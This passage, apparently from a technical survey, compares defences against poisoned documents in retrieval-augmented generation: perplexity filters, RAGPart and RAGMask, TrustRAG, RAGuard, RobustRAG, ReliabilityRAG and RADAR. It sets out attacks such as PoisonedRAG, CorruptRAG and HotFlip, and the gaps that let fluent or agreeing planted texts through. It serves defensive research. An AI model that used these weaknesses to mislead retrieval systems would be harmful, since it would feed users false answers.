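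Kim and colleagues nevertheless report that RAGDefender remained effective on HotpotQA with one planted passage. With Vicuna 7B as the generator, the attack success rate was 20%, the same as when planted and genuine passages were equal in number. RAGDefender uses its other counting method on HotpotQA, so the argument about the smaller group doesn't apply. One planted passage also misleads a generator less often than several do, so the filter may not be the only reason for the result.

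Zhou and colleagues designed the first stage of TrustRAG to keep the documents when there is only one planted text and leave the decision to the second stage, which consults the generator. The first stage alone gives little protection in this case, lowering the ASR only from 39% to 35% with GPT-4o on NQ.

### Perplexity filtering

A perplexity filter can examine one document at a time, so it doesn't need a group. Perplexity measures how surprising a text is to a language model. For a text of n tokens, it is

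PPL = exp(−(1/n) · Σ log p(x_i | x_1, …, x_{i−1})),

where p is the probability that the model gives each token after reading the ones before it. If the model gave every token a probability of 1 in 100, the perplexity would be 100. The filter removes documents above a chosen threshold. A small separate model can do the scoring, so the filter needs nothing from the generator.

The idea suits attacks that search for tokens by following the retriever's gradients, since these often leave strings of gibberish in the document. Pathmanathan, Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues (2025), in *RAGPart & RAGMask*, measured perplexity with GPT-2 for four ways of making a document retrievable. HotFlip swaps tokens under the guidance of gradients, either in one place or spread through the document. A simpler attack copies the question into the document. The fourth, AdvRAGgen, is their own and uses a language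 model trained to paraphrase a malicious document. They rewarded the model when the paraphrase kept the document's meaning, came close to the question in the retriever's embedding space, and shared little wording with the question. On NQ, documents without poison had a perplexity of 143. Those with a copied question had 119 and those from AdvRAGgen had 74, whichever retriever the attack was aimed at. For HotFlip, the perplexity depended on the retriever:

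| Retriever under attack | HotFlip in one place | HotFlip spread out |
|---|---|---|
| Contriever | 989 | 1,827 |
| ANCE | 5,726 | 12,021 |
| Multilingual E5 | 113 | 392 |
| GTE Large | 224 | 447 |

A perplexity threshold of 200 would separate most of the HotFlip documents from ordinary ones, but it would miss the fluent attacks, whose documents have lower perplexity under GPT-2 than genuine text. A threshold low enough to catch AdvRAGgen would probably also remove most of the corpus.

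Even gradient-based attacks don't always raise perplexity. HotFlip documents aimed at Multilingual E5 had a perplexity of 113, below the 143 of ordinary documents, although Pathmanathan and colleagues describe perplexity filters as effective against gradient-based attacks. On FiQA, a dataset of financial questions, HotFlip documents also had lower perplexity than ordinary ones for both E5 and GTE Large. Some retrievers seem to need less gibberish to fool them, so whether the filter works depends partly on which retriever it protects.

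Researchers have disagreed about how well a perplexity filter can separate malicious documents from clean ones. Zhou and colleagues measured considerable overlap in perplexity between the two, whereas they report that Shafran and colleagues found a marked difference. The findings may differ because they concern different texts. Shafran and colleagues built many of their blocker documents by replacing a row of exclamation marks token by token, which is unlikely to produce normal English. An attacker who has a language model write the passage avoids this problem.

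Pathmanathan and colleagues also tried paraphrasing each document with Llama 3.3 70B before retrieval. Paraphrasing breaks up an optimised string but not a fluent statement, since a good paraphrase preserves its meaning.

### RAGPart and RAGMask: filtering at the retriever

A planted document does no harm if the retriever never returns it. RAGPart and RAGMask both try to prevent a small part of a document's text from making the whole document rank highly.

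RAGPart cuts each document into N fragments and embeds each fragment separately. For every combination of k fragments, it averages their embeddings into one vector, so each document has ten vectors when N = 5 and k = 3. In that case, RAGPart builds ten databases, one for each combination, searches all of them, and returns the documents that appear most often in the ten lists of results.

This works because a fragment of a document tends to have an embedding close to that of the whole. Contriever's training encourages this by treating a randomly cropped part of a document as equivalent to the full text, and Pathmanathan and colleagues observed similar behaviour in the other retrievers they tested. Averaging therefore changes an ordinary document's embedding little. If an attacker's string sits in one fragment of an otherwise irrelevant document, the harmless fragments dilute its effect on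 the average.

RAGPart's defence depends on embedding the fragments before combining them. If it joined the text of three fragments first, the attacker's string would be in the input and could dominate the embedding. This simpler version failed against all the attacks in the paper's tests.

Pathmanathan and colleagues also give a condition under which RAGPart should resist one poisoned document with n_p poisoned fragments. They assume that averaging neutralises a combination with one poisoned fragment, and that only combinations with two or more are dangerous. Writing C(a, b) for the number of ways to choose b items from a, the dangerous combinations must be fewer than half of the total:

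C(N, k) − C(N − n_p, k) − n_p · C(N − n_p, k − 1) < ½ · C(N, k).

With N = 5, k = 3 and two poisoned fragments, the left side is 10 − 1 − 6 = 3, which is below 5, so the condition holds. With three poisoned fragments, it is 10 − 0 − 3 = 7, and the condition fails. The condition gets stricter with more poisoned documents, because the factor ½ becomes 1/(n_a + 1) for n_a of them. The same setting with two poisoned fragments therefore tolerates two poisoned documents but not three, which is how many the attacker had per question in the experiments. The result also assumes that one poisoned fragment is harmless, which depends on how strongly the attacker has optimised it.

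RAGMask works on the search results and leaves the stored embeddings alone. It retrieves more documents than it needs, masks a few tokens of each document at a time, and recalculates the document's similarity to the question. If v is the original similarity and v′ is the similarity after masking, RAGMask keeps the tokens when

v′ + δ > v

and discards them otherwise. Suppose a document has a similarity of 0.82 and δ is 0.10. Masking most parts lowers the similarity to about 0.79, so those parts stay. Masking one string lowers it to 0.60, so RAGMask deletes that string. It then ranks the documents again by their cleaned text, and a document that depended on the string will probably drop out.

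Pathmanathan and colleagues tested both methods on 512 questions with four retrievers, on NQ and FiQA. For each question, they chose three irrelevant documents at random and let the attacker add text to make them retrievable. They counted an attack as successful if the retriever returned at least one poisoned document, so their ASR doesn't measure the effect on the final answer. Both defences lowered this rate against all four attacks, including the fluent ones that had defeated paraphrasing and perplexity filtering. RAGPart lowered it slightly more, but RAGMask was better at still retrieving documents that answered the question.

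That set-up favours the defences, since the attacker starts with an irrelevant document and only the added text connects it to the question. A typical *PoisonedRAG* passage is entirely about the question. Cutting it into five fragments leaves each one on topic, and masking a few words leaves the rest relevant. Even if RAGMask deleted the copied question, the passage could still be retrieved, as it was on HotpotQA in the original experiments. Pathmanathan and colleagues acknowledge this limit with the example of a document that says the capital of France is Berlin. A retriever measures similarity of meaning, so this document is an excellent match for a question about France's capital.

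RAGPart and RAGMask need no training, but they differ in how easily an operator can add them. RAGMask needs the retriever's encoder when a question arrives. RAGPart requires the operator to re-embed the whole corpus and store several vectors per document. With ten combinations per text, NQ's 2.7 million texts would require 27 million vectors.

### What must be true of the documents

RAGPart and RAGMask can work against a single planted document, as long as the attacker's influence comes from a small part of it. The filters that compare documents only work when there are several similarly written planted texts among more varied harmless ones.

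The attacker chooses how many texts to plant and how similar to make them. CorruptRAG needs only one text per question. An attacker who plants more can vary their wording or split them into separate groups. Separate groups are a problem for GuardRAG, which removes only one.

How much the harmless texts vary depends on the corpus and the question, and the margin separating them from planted texts can be small. With black-box *PoisonedRAG* on MS MARCO, Jiao and colleagues found that planted texts were closer to harmless documents (an average distance of 0.60) than harmless documents were to each other (0.68), perhaps because a text written for the question stays on topic while web pages often cover other subjects. GuardRAG could still find most of the planted texts because they were only 0.38 apart, but a slightly loose threshold would group harmless documents with them.

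A company's files may be less varied than web pages. For example, ten departments may keep their own versions of one policy, and successive manuals for a product may repeat most of their text. Removing near-duplicates deals with exact copies but not paraphrases, and GuardRAG can mistake a group of harmless paraphrases for an attack.

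## How can the generator itself be used to judge the documents?

Filters that compare documents usually miss a single planted text, but the generator may have learned information in training that contradicts it. For example, a model that learned that Sam Altman runs OpenAI may be able to recognise that a document naming Tim Cook is wrong, even if no other retrieved document mentions the subject. Several training-free defences use the generator to judge documents in this way. The simplest adds a warning to the generator's prompt, and the most demanding makes the generator answer the same question six times.

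### Warnings and detection prompts

An operator can warn the generator in its prompt that the documents may contain an attack, or ask a language model to check the input for one before the generator answers. Both ideas come from work on prompt injection. In April 2025, Zhang and colleagues adapted them to RAG and tested them on NQ with one planted text per question.

| Planted text | ASR, no defence | ASR, warning | ASR, detection prompt | Attacks flagged | Harmless cases flagged |
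|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Injected instruction | 78% | 63% | 6% | 95% | 1% |
| CorruptRAG, main version | 94% | 94% | 94% | 10% | 20% |
| CorruptRAG, rewritten as knowledge | 93% | 92% | 92% | 10% | 20% |

The detection prompt worked very well against injected instructions, but against CorruptRAG it flagged harmless cases twice as often as attacks. A CorruptRAG text contains no command, so a model can only recognise it by comparing its claim with other text it has been given or with knowledge from its training. The models tested are now old, and a current one might detect more of these attacks, but a prompt written to catch commands does little to make it flag a false claim.

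### InstructRAG and AstuteRAG

InstructRAG (Wei, Chen and Meng, 2024) makes the generator reason about the documents before it answers. Zhou and colleagues describe the model as learning to separate useful text from noise using rationales it generated itself. In the in-context version, these rationales go into the prompt as worked examples, so no weights change. The generator then answers a new question in a single call, with no separate step for writing out knowledge from its training. It relies on its reasoning to choose between conflicting documents.

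AstuteRAG, published by Wang and colleagues in the same year, does include such a step. The generator first writes down relevant information from its training, then merges it with the retrieved documents in one or more rounds and answers from the result. A planted text naming Tim Cook therefore has to compete with the generator's own text naming Sam Altman, even when the retriever has found no genuine document on the subject.

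### TrustRAG's three calls

The second stage of TrustRAG works similarly, with one round of merging. Suppose its first stage, the clustering filter, lets through five documents. One is planted and names Tim Cook as CEO of OpenAI, two genuine ones name Sam Altman, and two mention the company without naming a CEO.

1. The first call contains the question and no documents. The prompt asks for a short text, under 50 words, with accurate information that answers the question, and tells the model to write "I don't know" if it is unsure. The model writes that Sam Altman is the CEO.
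2. The second call contains this text, the five documents and the question. The prompt asks the model to combine the information that agrees. It should leave out documents that give a specific answer without context, that try to tell the system how to answer, or that are irrelevant or conflict with the rest. The Cook document contradicts three other texts, so the model drops it and writes a summary naming Altman.
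3. The third call contains the question, the summary and the text from the first call. The prompt labels the summary as external information and the text as the model's own knowledge. It warns that the external information may be unreliable, and asks the model to judge this and give the best answer it can. The model answers "Sam Altman".

Zhou and colleagues have the generator write only one text from memory, at temperature 0, because they found in preliminary experiments that generating several texts at different temperatures could introduce made-up facts. In the workshop version of their paper, they describe the third call as a choice between internal and external knowledge, "but not both".

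The prompt does not enforce that choice. In one of Zhou and colleagues' own cases, the question is where the San Jose Sharks play. A planted text gives Levi's Stadium as the answer, while a genuine document and the model's memory both give the SAP Center. The second call dropped the planted text, as intended. In the third call, the model wrote that it was relying on both sources and gave a street address that came only from its memory.

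The two sources are not independent either, because the second call mixes the model's memory into the summary that the third call treats as external. In another case, the question was how many seasons the television series *The O.C.* had. The first stage removed two planted texts that claimed five. Of the three documents left, one was about a catchphrase from the series, and the other two were about pepper spray, whose active ingredient is also abbreviated OC. The second call discarded all three, so its summary was the model's own text, word for word. The third call therefore compared the model's text with a copy of it, and judged the "external" summary trustworthy partly because it agreed with the model's own knowledge. The final answer, four seasons, was still correct.

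One rule in the second prompt treats specific answers with almost no context as a reason to exclude a document, so it could also remove useful documents such as a staff directory or a price list.

### Which steps do the work

Zhou and colleagues removed parts of TrustRAG one at a time and tested InstructRAG and AstuteRAG on the same questions. The table combines their results on NQ with Llama 3.1 8B. The number of planted texts is how many were added to the corpus for each question.

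| Set-up | ACC, none planted | ACC, one planted | ASR, one planted | ACC, five planted | ASR, five planted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 71% | 26% | 73% | 2% | 98% |
| InstructRAG, in-context version | 68% | 58% | 37% | 27% | 69% |
| AstuteRAG | 75% | 77% | 11% | 61% | 29% |
| TrustRAG, complete | 82% | 82% | 9% | 83% | 2% |
| TrustRAG without clustering | 81% | 69% | 18% | 55% | 39% |
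| TrustRAG without the text from memory | 64% | 50% | 34% | 75% | 3% |
| TrustRAG without the final assessment | 78% | 69% | 21% | 78% | 2% |
| TrustRAG, first stage only | 65% | 43% | 50% | 67% | 6% |

With one planted text, the text from memory makes the largest difference of any single step. Without it, the ASR rises from 9% to 34% and accuracy drops by 32 points. Even with no planted text, leaving out this step lowers accuracy by 18 points, to below that of the undefended system. So filtering and merging the documents seems to lose some correct answers, but the model's memory more than makes up for them.

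With five planted texts, the clustering filter matters most. When Zhou and colleagues switched it off, the attack succeeded on 39% of the 100 questions and accuracy was 55%. Llama can answer 70% of the questions without any documents, so it got at least 15 wrong that it could have answered without them. Knowing the answer evidently doesn't always protect a model when several documents contradict it.

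AstuteRAG did better than TrustRAG without clustering, with an ASR of 11% against 18% for one planted text and 29% against 39% for five. The same was true on HotpotQA. TrustRAG's lead over AstuteRAG therefore seems to come mainly from the clustering filter, although Zhou and colleagues also credit the simpler second stage with reducing the risk of made-up facts. (The results for MS MARCO can't settle this. All eleven figures for AstuteRAG there are identical to those for InstructRAG on HotpotQA, so one of the two rows is probably a copying error.)

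InstructRAG gave the least protection of the three. It can work very well with clean documents, raising Llama's accuracy on HotpotQA from 71% to 83%. But its purpose is to help a model find the useful document among irrelevant ones, and a planted text written for the question can look like the most useful one. With GPT-4o on HotpotQA, InstructRAG even raised the attack success rate for one planted text from 48% to 63%.

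### RAGuard: answering again without each document

The second layer of RAGuard, which Kumar and colleagues call ZKIP, measures how much each document affects the generator's answer, rather than asking the generator to assess the documents. The generator answers once with all k documents and then k more times, leaving out a different document each time, so five documents require six answers.

For each document i, the filter calculates two quantities. The first is the similarity in meaning between the full answer y and the answer y₋ᵢ written without the document:

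s_i = cos(h(y), h(y₋ᵢ)),

where h turns an answer into an embedding. The second is the change in the generator's uncertainty:

ΔH_i = H(all documents) − H(all documents except i).

H is the entropy of the answer, which is high when the generator has no clear favourite among the possible answers. Calculating it exactly would require the probability of every possible answer, so Kumar and colleagues estimate it from the probabilities of the tokens in the one answer the generator wrote. A positive ΔH_i means that the generator became more certain once the document was gone. The suspicion score is

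A_i = (1 − s_i) + 0.5 · max(0, ΔH_i),

and the filter removes the document with the highest score.

Suppose a planted text makes the generator answer "Tim Cook" with an entropy of 0.9. Without the text, it answers "Sam Altman" with an entropy of 0.3, and the two answers have a similarity of 0.4. The planted text scores 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.6, or 0.9. Leaving out any one of the four genuine documents hardly changes the answer, so those score close to zero. The filter removes the planted text, and the generator answers "Sam Altman".

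Kumar and colleagues argue that this differs from asking which document matters most, because removing a planted text should make the model more certain, while removing a genuine one should not. But only the second term of the score depends on certainty. The first rises whenever the answer changes, even if it gets worse. Suppose there are no planted texts and only one genuine document names Altman. Without that document, the generator answers "I don't know", the similarity is again 0.4, and the uncertainty goes up, so the second term is zero. The document still scores 0.6, probably the highest in the set, and the filter may remove the only useful source. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that a harmless document with a unique fact can be flagged. They have not yet tested the two terms separately.

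Their main result is an ASR of 0.000 on NQ with either 10% or 30% of the passages poisoned. The filter achieved this with both the ordinary and the fine-tuned retriever, so it does not depend on the trained layer that comes with it, and an operator could use it alone as a training-free defence.

No attacks succeeded with the filter, but the attack was already weak without it. It had succeeded on at most 10% of the questions that had a poisoned passage (7 of 69), far less often than *PoisonedRAG*. Kumar and colleagues used only their own rewritten passages as poison, and allowed at most one among the five retrieved. Zero successes in 69 questions is also statistically compatible with a true success rate of up to about 4%, and zero in 190, the number at 30% poisoning, with a rate of up to about 1.6%. The filter probably did help, but this test can't show how it would handle a stronger attack.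 Kumar and colleagues say the result is no guarantee, and name *PoisonedRAG* as one of the most important attacks to test next.

They also trained classifiers to recognise poisoned documents from eight features, including the shift in meaning and the change in entropy. A linear classifier reached an AUROC of 0.57, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is a perfect ranking, and a more complex one reached 0.81. They conclude that the features contain a real but nonlinear signal. However, the filter's own score is nearly a weighted sum of two of these features, which makes it more like the weaker classifier. (The features came from FLAN-T5-small, a much smaller generator than the GPT-4o-mini of the main tests, so the comparison is rough.)

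The method has a more basic problem when two planted texts agree. If both name Tim Cook, the generator still answers "Tim Cook" when either one is removed, so both score close to zero. Kumar and colleagues call this the central known weakness of the method. They have written a version that removes one document, repeats the test on the rest and may then remove another, but they have not reported results for it. This would help only if the first round removed a planted text, and in this example neither planted text's score stands out.

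The filter can also miss a small falsehood. If a planted text changes a date by one year, the two answers have almost identical embeddings, and a generator that accepts the text won't become less certain. If the generator is guessing regardless of which documents it has, every score is high and the filter removes documents more or less at random.

### How much depends on what the model remembers

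AstuteRAG and TrustRAG assume that the generator knows enough to contradict a planted text. This assumption looks safe on the usual benchmarks. The table shows the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B in Zhou and colleagues' tests.

| Dataset | No documents | Clean documents, no defence | TrustRAG, one planted text |
|---|---|---|---|
| NQ | 70% | 71% | 82% |
| HotpotQA | 38% | 71% | 66% |
| MS MARCO | 75% | 79% | 83% |

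On NQ, clean documents added one point for Llama and nothing for GPT-4o, which scored 76% either way. A system that threw away every document would do about as well there as an ordinary one, and no planted text could affect it. Mistral Nemo scored higher on NQ without documents (70%) than with TrustRAG and one planted text (67%).

Even on HotpotQA, which looks like a fairer test because Llama seems to need the documents, TrustRAG's accuracy under heavy attack must have come largely from the models' memory. Hints in the planted texts may have helped. When Zhou and colleagues planted five texts per question, these made up about 99% of what the retriever returned, yet TrustRAG with Llama still answered 67% of questions correctly. With one planted text and four other documents, it answered 66% correctly. The difference was also three points or less for GPT-4o and Mistral Nemo. The 38% in the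 table may therefore understate what Llama knows, for instance because the closed-book prompt drew out less of it.

The best evidence that TrustRAG can help without much closed-book knowledge comes from RAMDocs, a dataset with conflicting and misleading documents, where the score without documents was 5.8%. With Llama 3.3 70B, ordinary RAG answered 32.6% correctly, AstuteRAG 31.8% and TrustRAG 39.6%. TrustRAG's seven-point gain over ordinary RAG suggests that comparing documents has some value in itself, though the gain is small next to those on attacked NQ questions. RAMDocs builds on questions about different people or things with the same name, so the low closed-book score may be partly due to ambiguity rather than missing knowledge. The dataset also has no single false answer for an attacker to target, so Zhou and colleagues could not measure an ASR.

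TrustRAG can fail on questions about recent events. Suppose OpenAI appointed a new CEO last week. Because the generator's training ended before the change, it names Sam Altman in TrustRAG's first call instead of answering "I don't know". Most retrieved documents are older and also name him, while one news report names the successor. The second prompt instructs the model to leave out conflicting documents and favour the most consistent ones, so it may well discard the only correct source. The defence would then cause an error without any attacker, on the kind of question people use RAG to answer.

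A CorruptRAG text is hard to tell from a genuine update because a real news report about a new CEO also implies that older sources are out of date. The model's memory can't help it choose between the two. The leave-one-out filter has the same difficulty when only one retrieved document reports the change, since removing that document switches the answer back to Altman. Several independent reports would help both defences, but they may not exist in the first hours after an event.

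A generator has usually not been trained on a company's internal files. If asked how much notice an employee must give, it should write "I don't know" in the first call. TrustRAG then has to choose between the genuine policy and a planted one using the documents alone. The version without the text from memory had an ASR of 34% on NQ with one planted text, which gives a rough idea of how this might go. The ASR on company data could be higher, because Llama could still recall many of the NQ answers while judging the documents but would have no memory of the company's policy.

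Larger models don't solve this problem, because the notice policy isn't in their training data either, although they contain more public knowledge. With five planted texts on NQ, TrustRAG's accuracy was 55% with a Llama model of 1 billion parameters and 83% with one of 8 billion, which Zhou and colleagues attribute partly to more informative internal knowledge. The leave-one-out filter may remove the genuine policy if it is the only document containing the answer, because leaving it out changes the model's output. Kumar and colleagues suggest adding further rules or some labelled examples to reduce such errors, but labelled examples would make the filter less clearly training-free.

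Without documents, Llama failed to answer 30% of the NQ questions correctly. When the model lacks an answer, the instruction to write "I don't know" may keep it from adding false text, but the instruction doesn't help when the model is confidently wrong. Its false text then enters the second call alongside the documents and can count against the genuine ones. In the *O.C.* example, no remaining document gave the number of seasons. If the model had answered five instead of four, the error would have passed into the summary, and the summary would have agreed with the model's own knowledge in the final check.

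Zhou and colleagues treat the model's internal knowledge as a consensus drawn from a large amount of training data, which can fill gaps in the documents and counter false ones. That is reasonable for well-known facts such as where the San Jose Sharks play. However, they offer no separate safeguard for questions on which the model's memory is outdated or wrong, and the limitations they list concern images and other non-text data. An operator can estimate the risk before adopting such a defence by asking the generator a sample of real user questions without any documents, and counting confident wrong answers separately from "I don't know" responses.

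## How do defences compare documents with one another, and what can be proved?

A vote among the documents might settle a disagreement that the generator's memory can't. *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) introduced RobustRAG, which takes such a vote. The generator answers from each document separately, so a planted document gets only one vote, however persuasive it is. This design also made it possible to prove that, for some questions, no attack within a stated limit can succeed. Three later defences, ReliabilityRAG, RADAR and MIRAGE, look for contradictions between documents.

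### RobustRAG: one vote per document

An ordinary generator reads all the documents together, so a command in one of them can control the whole answer. RobustRAG keeps them apart:

1. The generator answers the question from each document alone, or writes "I don't know" if the document has no relevant information.
2. RobustRAG extracts keywords from each answer, mainly names, nouns, numbers, adjectives and short phrases made of these. A keyword counts once per answer, so repeating it gains nothing.
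3. It adds up the counts and keeps the keywords that reach a threshold.
4. The generator answers again from the question and the remaining keywords, without any documents.

Xiang and colleagues count keywords because a simple vote would treat "Sam Altman" and "The CEO is Sam Altman" as different answers. The threshold is

μ = min(α · n, β),

where n is the number of answers other than "I don't know", α is a fraction and β is an upper limit. When few documents yield an answer, the threshold falls, so that RobustRAG doesn't discard every keyword.

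Suppose the retriever returns five documents about the CEO of OpenAI, each of which yields an answer, with α = 0.3 and β = 3. The threshold is 1.5, so a keyword needs two votes. If one document is planted, "Sam Altman" gets four votes and "Tim Cook" gets one, so only "Sam Altman" remains.

If three documents are planted, "Tim Cook" has three votes and "Sam Altman" has two. Both remain, and the generator has to choose between them without the counts. If one of the two genuine documents doesn't name the CEO, n drops to four and the threshold to 1.2. "Sam Altman" then has only one vote, which is below the threshold, so the generator receives only "Tim Cook".

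Even a keyword from a single planted document can meet the threshold if few genuine documents yield an answer. With two genuine answers and one planted answer, the threshold is 0.9, so the planted keyword "Tim Cook" remains alongside "Sam Altman". The paper's default for short answers is α = 0.2, which allows a keyword with one vote to pass whenever n is five or less.

### What the certificate guarantees

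A certificate applies to one question. It is a proof that the quality of the answer can't fall below a level τ, whatever an attacker writes in up to k′ of the k retrieved documents:

M(r′, a) ≥ τ for every answer r′ that the attacker can bring about.

Here a is the correct answer and M is a score. For short questions, M is 1 if the output contains a and 0 otherwise. The attacker may know the defence, its settings, the model's weights and the question, and may place the planted documents at any rank.

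An attacker can write infinitely many texts, but their effect on the keyword counts is limited. Planting k′ documents pushes out the k′ lowest-ranked genuine ones and leaves the rest unchanged. Each planted document can then add at most one vote to any keyword, and can't take votes away. If c is a keyword's count among the remaining genuine documents, there are three possibilities:

- If c ≥ μ, the keyword always stays.
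- If c < μ − k′, it never stays.
- If c lies between these values, the attacker decides whether it stays.

Xiang and colleagues run the final call with every combination of the keywords that the attacker controls, and take the lowest score as τ. They repeat this for each number of planted documents that might yield an answer, because that number changes n and therefore μ. They skip these runs and set τ to zero if the attacker controls more than 15 keywords.

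In the five-document example with one planted text, suppose all four genuine answers name Sam Altman and one also contains the word "entrepreneur". With a threshold of 1.5, "Sam Altman" always stays, "Tim Cook" never stays because it has no genuine votes, and the attacker can decide whether "entrepreneur" stays. The final call can receive only two keyword lists, one with "entrepreneur" and one without. If the generator answers "Sam Altman" to both, the question is certified.

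The proof holds only if the threshold is above k′. Otherwise, a keyword can stay without any votes from genuine documents, and the number of possible lists is no longer finite. The paper's published procedure doesn't check that the threshold is high enough. With the default α and one planted document, it is too low whenever four or fewer genuine documents yield an answer. The certified figures for short answers are therefore sound only if the code leaves such questions uncertified.

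For multiple-choice questions, RobustRAG takes an ordinary majority vote, and a question is certified if the correct option leads by more than k′ votes. The table shows the share of questions certified with one planted document among ten. RealtimeQA's questions are about the news. For biographies, a language model scores the text from 0 to 100, and the figures are guaranteed minimum scores.

| Generator | RealtimeQA, multiple choice | RealtimeQA, short answers | NQ | Biographies |
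|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 71% | 38% | 26% | 46.6 |
| Llama 2 7B | 69% | 34% | 31% | 46.4 |
| GPT-3.5 | 69.6% | 37.8% | 37% | 24.0 |

A variant that uses token probabilities certified between 29% and 37% of the short-answer questions with the two open models. Xiang and colleagues sampled only 100 questions per dataset and 50 biographies, so differences of a few percentage points between models mean little.

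These results don't depend much on the generator's memory. Without documents, the three models answered 2% to 8% of the short RealtimeQA questions correctly, far fewer than RobustRAG certified.

The certified share of 38% is a minimum, so attacks may also fail on some of the other 62% of questions. With Mistral on short RealtimeQA questions, accuracy was 72% under both a prompt injection attack and a poisoning attack, so accuracy under the worst possible attack would be somewhere between 38% and 72%.

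An attacker who can edit existing documents, as on Wikipedia, is more dangerous than one who can only add documents, because an edit can remove the best genuine source. With Mistral and one edited document, the certified share fell from 38% to 28% on short RealtimeQA questions and from 26% to 20% on NQ. The share also falls as the number of planted documents rises. With three planted documents among ten, Xiang and colleagues could still certify over half of the multiple-choice questions, but with five they could certify none of the short RealtimeQA questions.

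An operator can't produce a certificate for a live question, because the calculation requires the correct answer and a set of documents known to be clean. The certified share therefore describes a test dataset. It also applies only to the generator that wrote the answers, with fixed prompts and no randomness in its output. RobustRAG can run with a new model straight away, but someone has to recalculate the certified share.

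### ReliabilityRAG: the largest consistent set

Reducing documents to keywords loses a lot of information, especially when the answer is long. *ReliabilityRAG* (Shen, Imana and colleagues, 2025) uses the separate answers only to decide which documents to keep, then gives the generator those documents in full.

Like RobustRAG, ReliabilityRAG has the generator answer from each document alone. It drops the documents that yield "I don't know" and compares every pair of remaining answers with a natural language inference (NLI) model, a small model trained to judge whether one statement supports another, contradicts it or does neither. If the probability of a contradiction is at least 0.5, ReliabilityRAG links the two documents in a graph. It then looks for the largest set of documents with no links between them, called a maximum independent set. With 20 documents, it can check all roughly one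 million subsets in milliseconds.

ReliabilityRAG uses search rank to break ties between equally large sets of mutually consistent documents. Suppose the first and third documents name Sam Altman, and the second and fourth name Tim Cook. ReliabilityRAG keeps the first and third because that pair includes the top-ranked document, and the generator answers "Sam Altman". If the attacker's document naming Tim Cook had ranked first, the generator would have answered "Tim Cook".

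Shen and colleagues argue that an attacker can't easily avoid contradictions, because a planted text that changes the answer has to disagree with the genuine ones. Their proof assumes that the NLI model makes no mistakes. The k − k′ genuine documents don't contradict one another, so they form a consistent set. Each of the k′ planted documents contradicts all the genuine ones, so a consistent set that contains a planted document contains no genuine ones and has at most k′ members. If k′ is less than half of k, the genuine set is the largest, and ReliabilityRAG selects exactly that set.

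A second theorem allows for mistakes but lowers the limit to k′ ≤ k/5. Let m be the number of genuine documents, ε₁ the rate at which the NLI model reports a contradiction between two genuine answers, and ε₂ the rate at which it misses one between a genuine and a planted answer. The theorem requires

ε₁ < a/m and ε₂ < ((1 − a)m − 1) / ((1 + δ)em)

for some a between 0 and ½ and some δ between 0 and 1, where e ≈ 2.718. The probability that a planted document gets into the selected set then shrinks exponentially as k grows. With ten documents, two of them planted, and a = ¼, ε₁ must be below about 3% and ε₂ below about 23%. With 100 documents and 20 planted, ε₁ must be below 0.3%. So the theorem promises more for larger sets, but only with an NLI model that raises fewer false alarms.

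Because the theorem applies only when k is large enough, Shen and colleagues also simulated sets of 10 and 20 documents. They assumed 5% false contradictions and either 20% or 40% missed ones. The chance of selecting a planted document stayed close to zero with up to about three planted documents in the set of 10, or seven in the set of 20.

Both the proof and the simulations assume that the NLI model's errors on different pairs are independent. This is doubtful, because genuine answers to a factual question tend to be nearly identical. If an attacker words an answer so that the model misses its contradiction with one genuine answer, the model will probably miss its contradiction with the others too.

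The theorems also cover only relevant documents, which may be few. In Shen and colleagues' data, the correct answer appeared word for word in 31% of the documents retrieved for an NQ question, 26% for RealtimeQA and 19% for TriviaQA. At the NQ rate, ten retrieved documents would include about three relevant ones. Adding one planted document would then make it a quarter of the relevant set, above the second theorem's limit of one-fifth, and adding three would match the number of genuine ones.

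False contradictions may be more common than the simulations assume. Kumar and Sahaym (2026), in *Ranking Is Not Deciding*, built their own version of the contradiction filter and tested it on NQ and on medical, financial and legal documents. It removed 42% of the harmless documents. In Shen and colleagues' tests, the original filter hardly lowered accuracy on clean NQ documents. The two versions may differ, but the results don't necessarily conflict, because a filter can discard many harmless documents without changing the answer if the remaining ones contain it.

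### RADAR: selection by minimum cut

Chen, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *RADAR*, weigh agreement and contradiction in a single calculation. The generator again answers from each document alone, and an NLI model scores how far each pair of answers agrees (M) and conflicts (C). RADAR then labels each document y = 1 to keep it or y = 0 to remove it, choosing the labels with the lowest total cost:

E(y) = Σ [y_i · F_i + (1 − y_i) · S_i] + Σ M_ij · |y_i − y_j|.

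F_i is the cost of keeping document i, S_i is the cost of removing it, and M_ij is the cost of separating two documents whose answers agree. The first two costs are

S_i = v_i · exp(−i/k) and F_i = Σ C_ij · v_j / Σ v_j,

where i is also the document's search rank and the sums in F_i run over all the other documents. The centrality v_i is high if a document agrees with many others that also agree with many. Removing a central, highly ranked document is therefore expensive, and so is keeping one that contradicts central documents.

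To find the labels with the lowest total penalty, RADAR treats the documents as points in a network between a "keep" terminal and a "remove" terminal, with the penalties as the strengths of the connections. The minimum cut is the set of connections with the lowest total strength whose removal separates the two terminals. Standard algorithms find this cut exactly, but the labels with the lowest total penalty are not necessarily correct.

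Suppose two answers have an agreement of 1 if they name the same CEO and a contradiction of 1 if they don't. If one of five documents is planted, each genuine document has a centrality of 0.5 and the planted one has zero. Keeping the planted document adds a penalty of 1 and removing it adds none, so RADAR removes it. If three of the five are planted, each planted document has a centrality of about 0.58 and the two genuine ones have zero, so RADAR removes the genuine ones. It would do so even if they ranked first and second, because the formula multiplies rank by centrality, which is zero for both. Real NLI scores are less extreme, but a highly ranked document that few others support still gets little benefit from its rank.

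Chen and colleagues designed RADAR for web search, where the documents for a question change over time. A vote, like TrustRAG's second stage, can suppress genuine news that only one document reports, and an attacker can plant many pages one day and few the next. RADAR therefore adds its previous answer to the network as an extra point, with a weight for keeping it of

S_old = πL / (πL + (1 − π)(1 − L)).

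Here π measures how well the answer agreed with the earlier documents, and L measures how well it agrees with the new ones. If π is 0.8, the weight is still 0.63 when L falls to 0.3, but it is 0.31 when L falls to 0.1. RADAR can therefore keep the old answer when some of the documents change, but tends to drop it when nearly all of them do. This helps against a brief or partial attack, but RADAR can't distinguish a real change of CEO from an attack that takes over nearly all the results.

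### MIRAGE: comparing individual claims

A biography may contain dozens of claims, only one of which is false, so a single answer per document is a poor summary of it. Eletter, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *MIRAGE*, treat each sentence as a claim. An NLI model compares sentences from different documents that share enough words, and MIRAGE links them as supporting or contradictory. It also searches for evidence against the most important claims. Each claim c gets a score,

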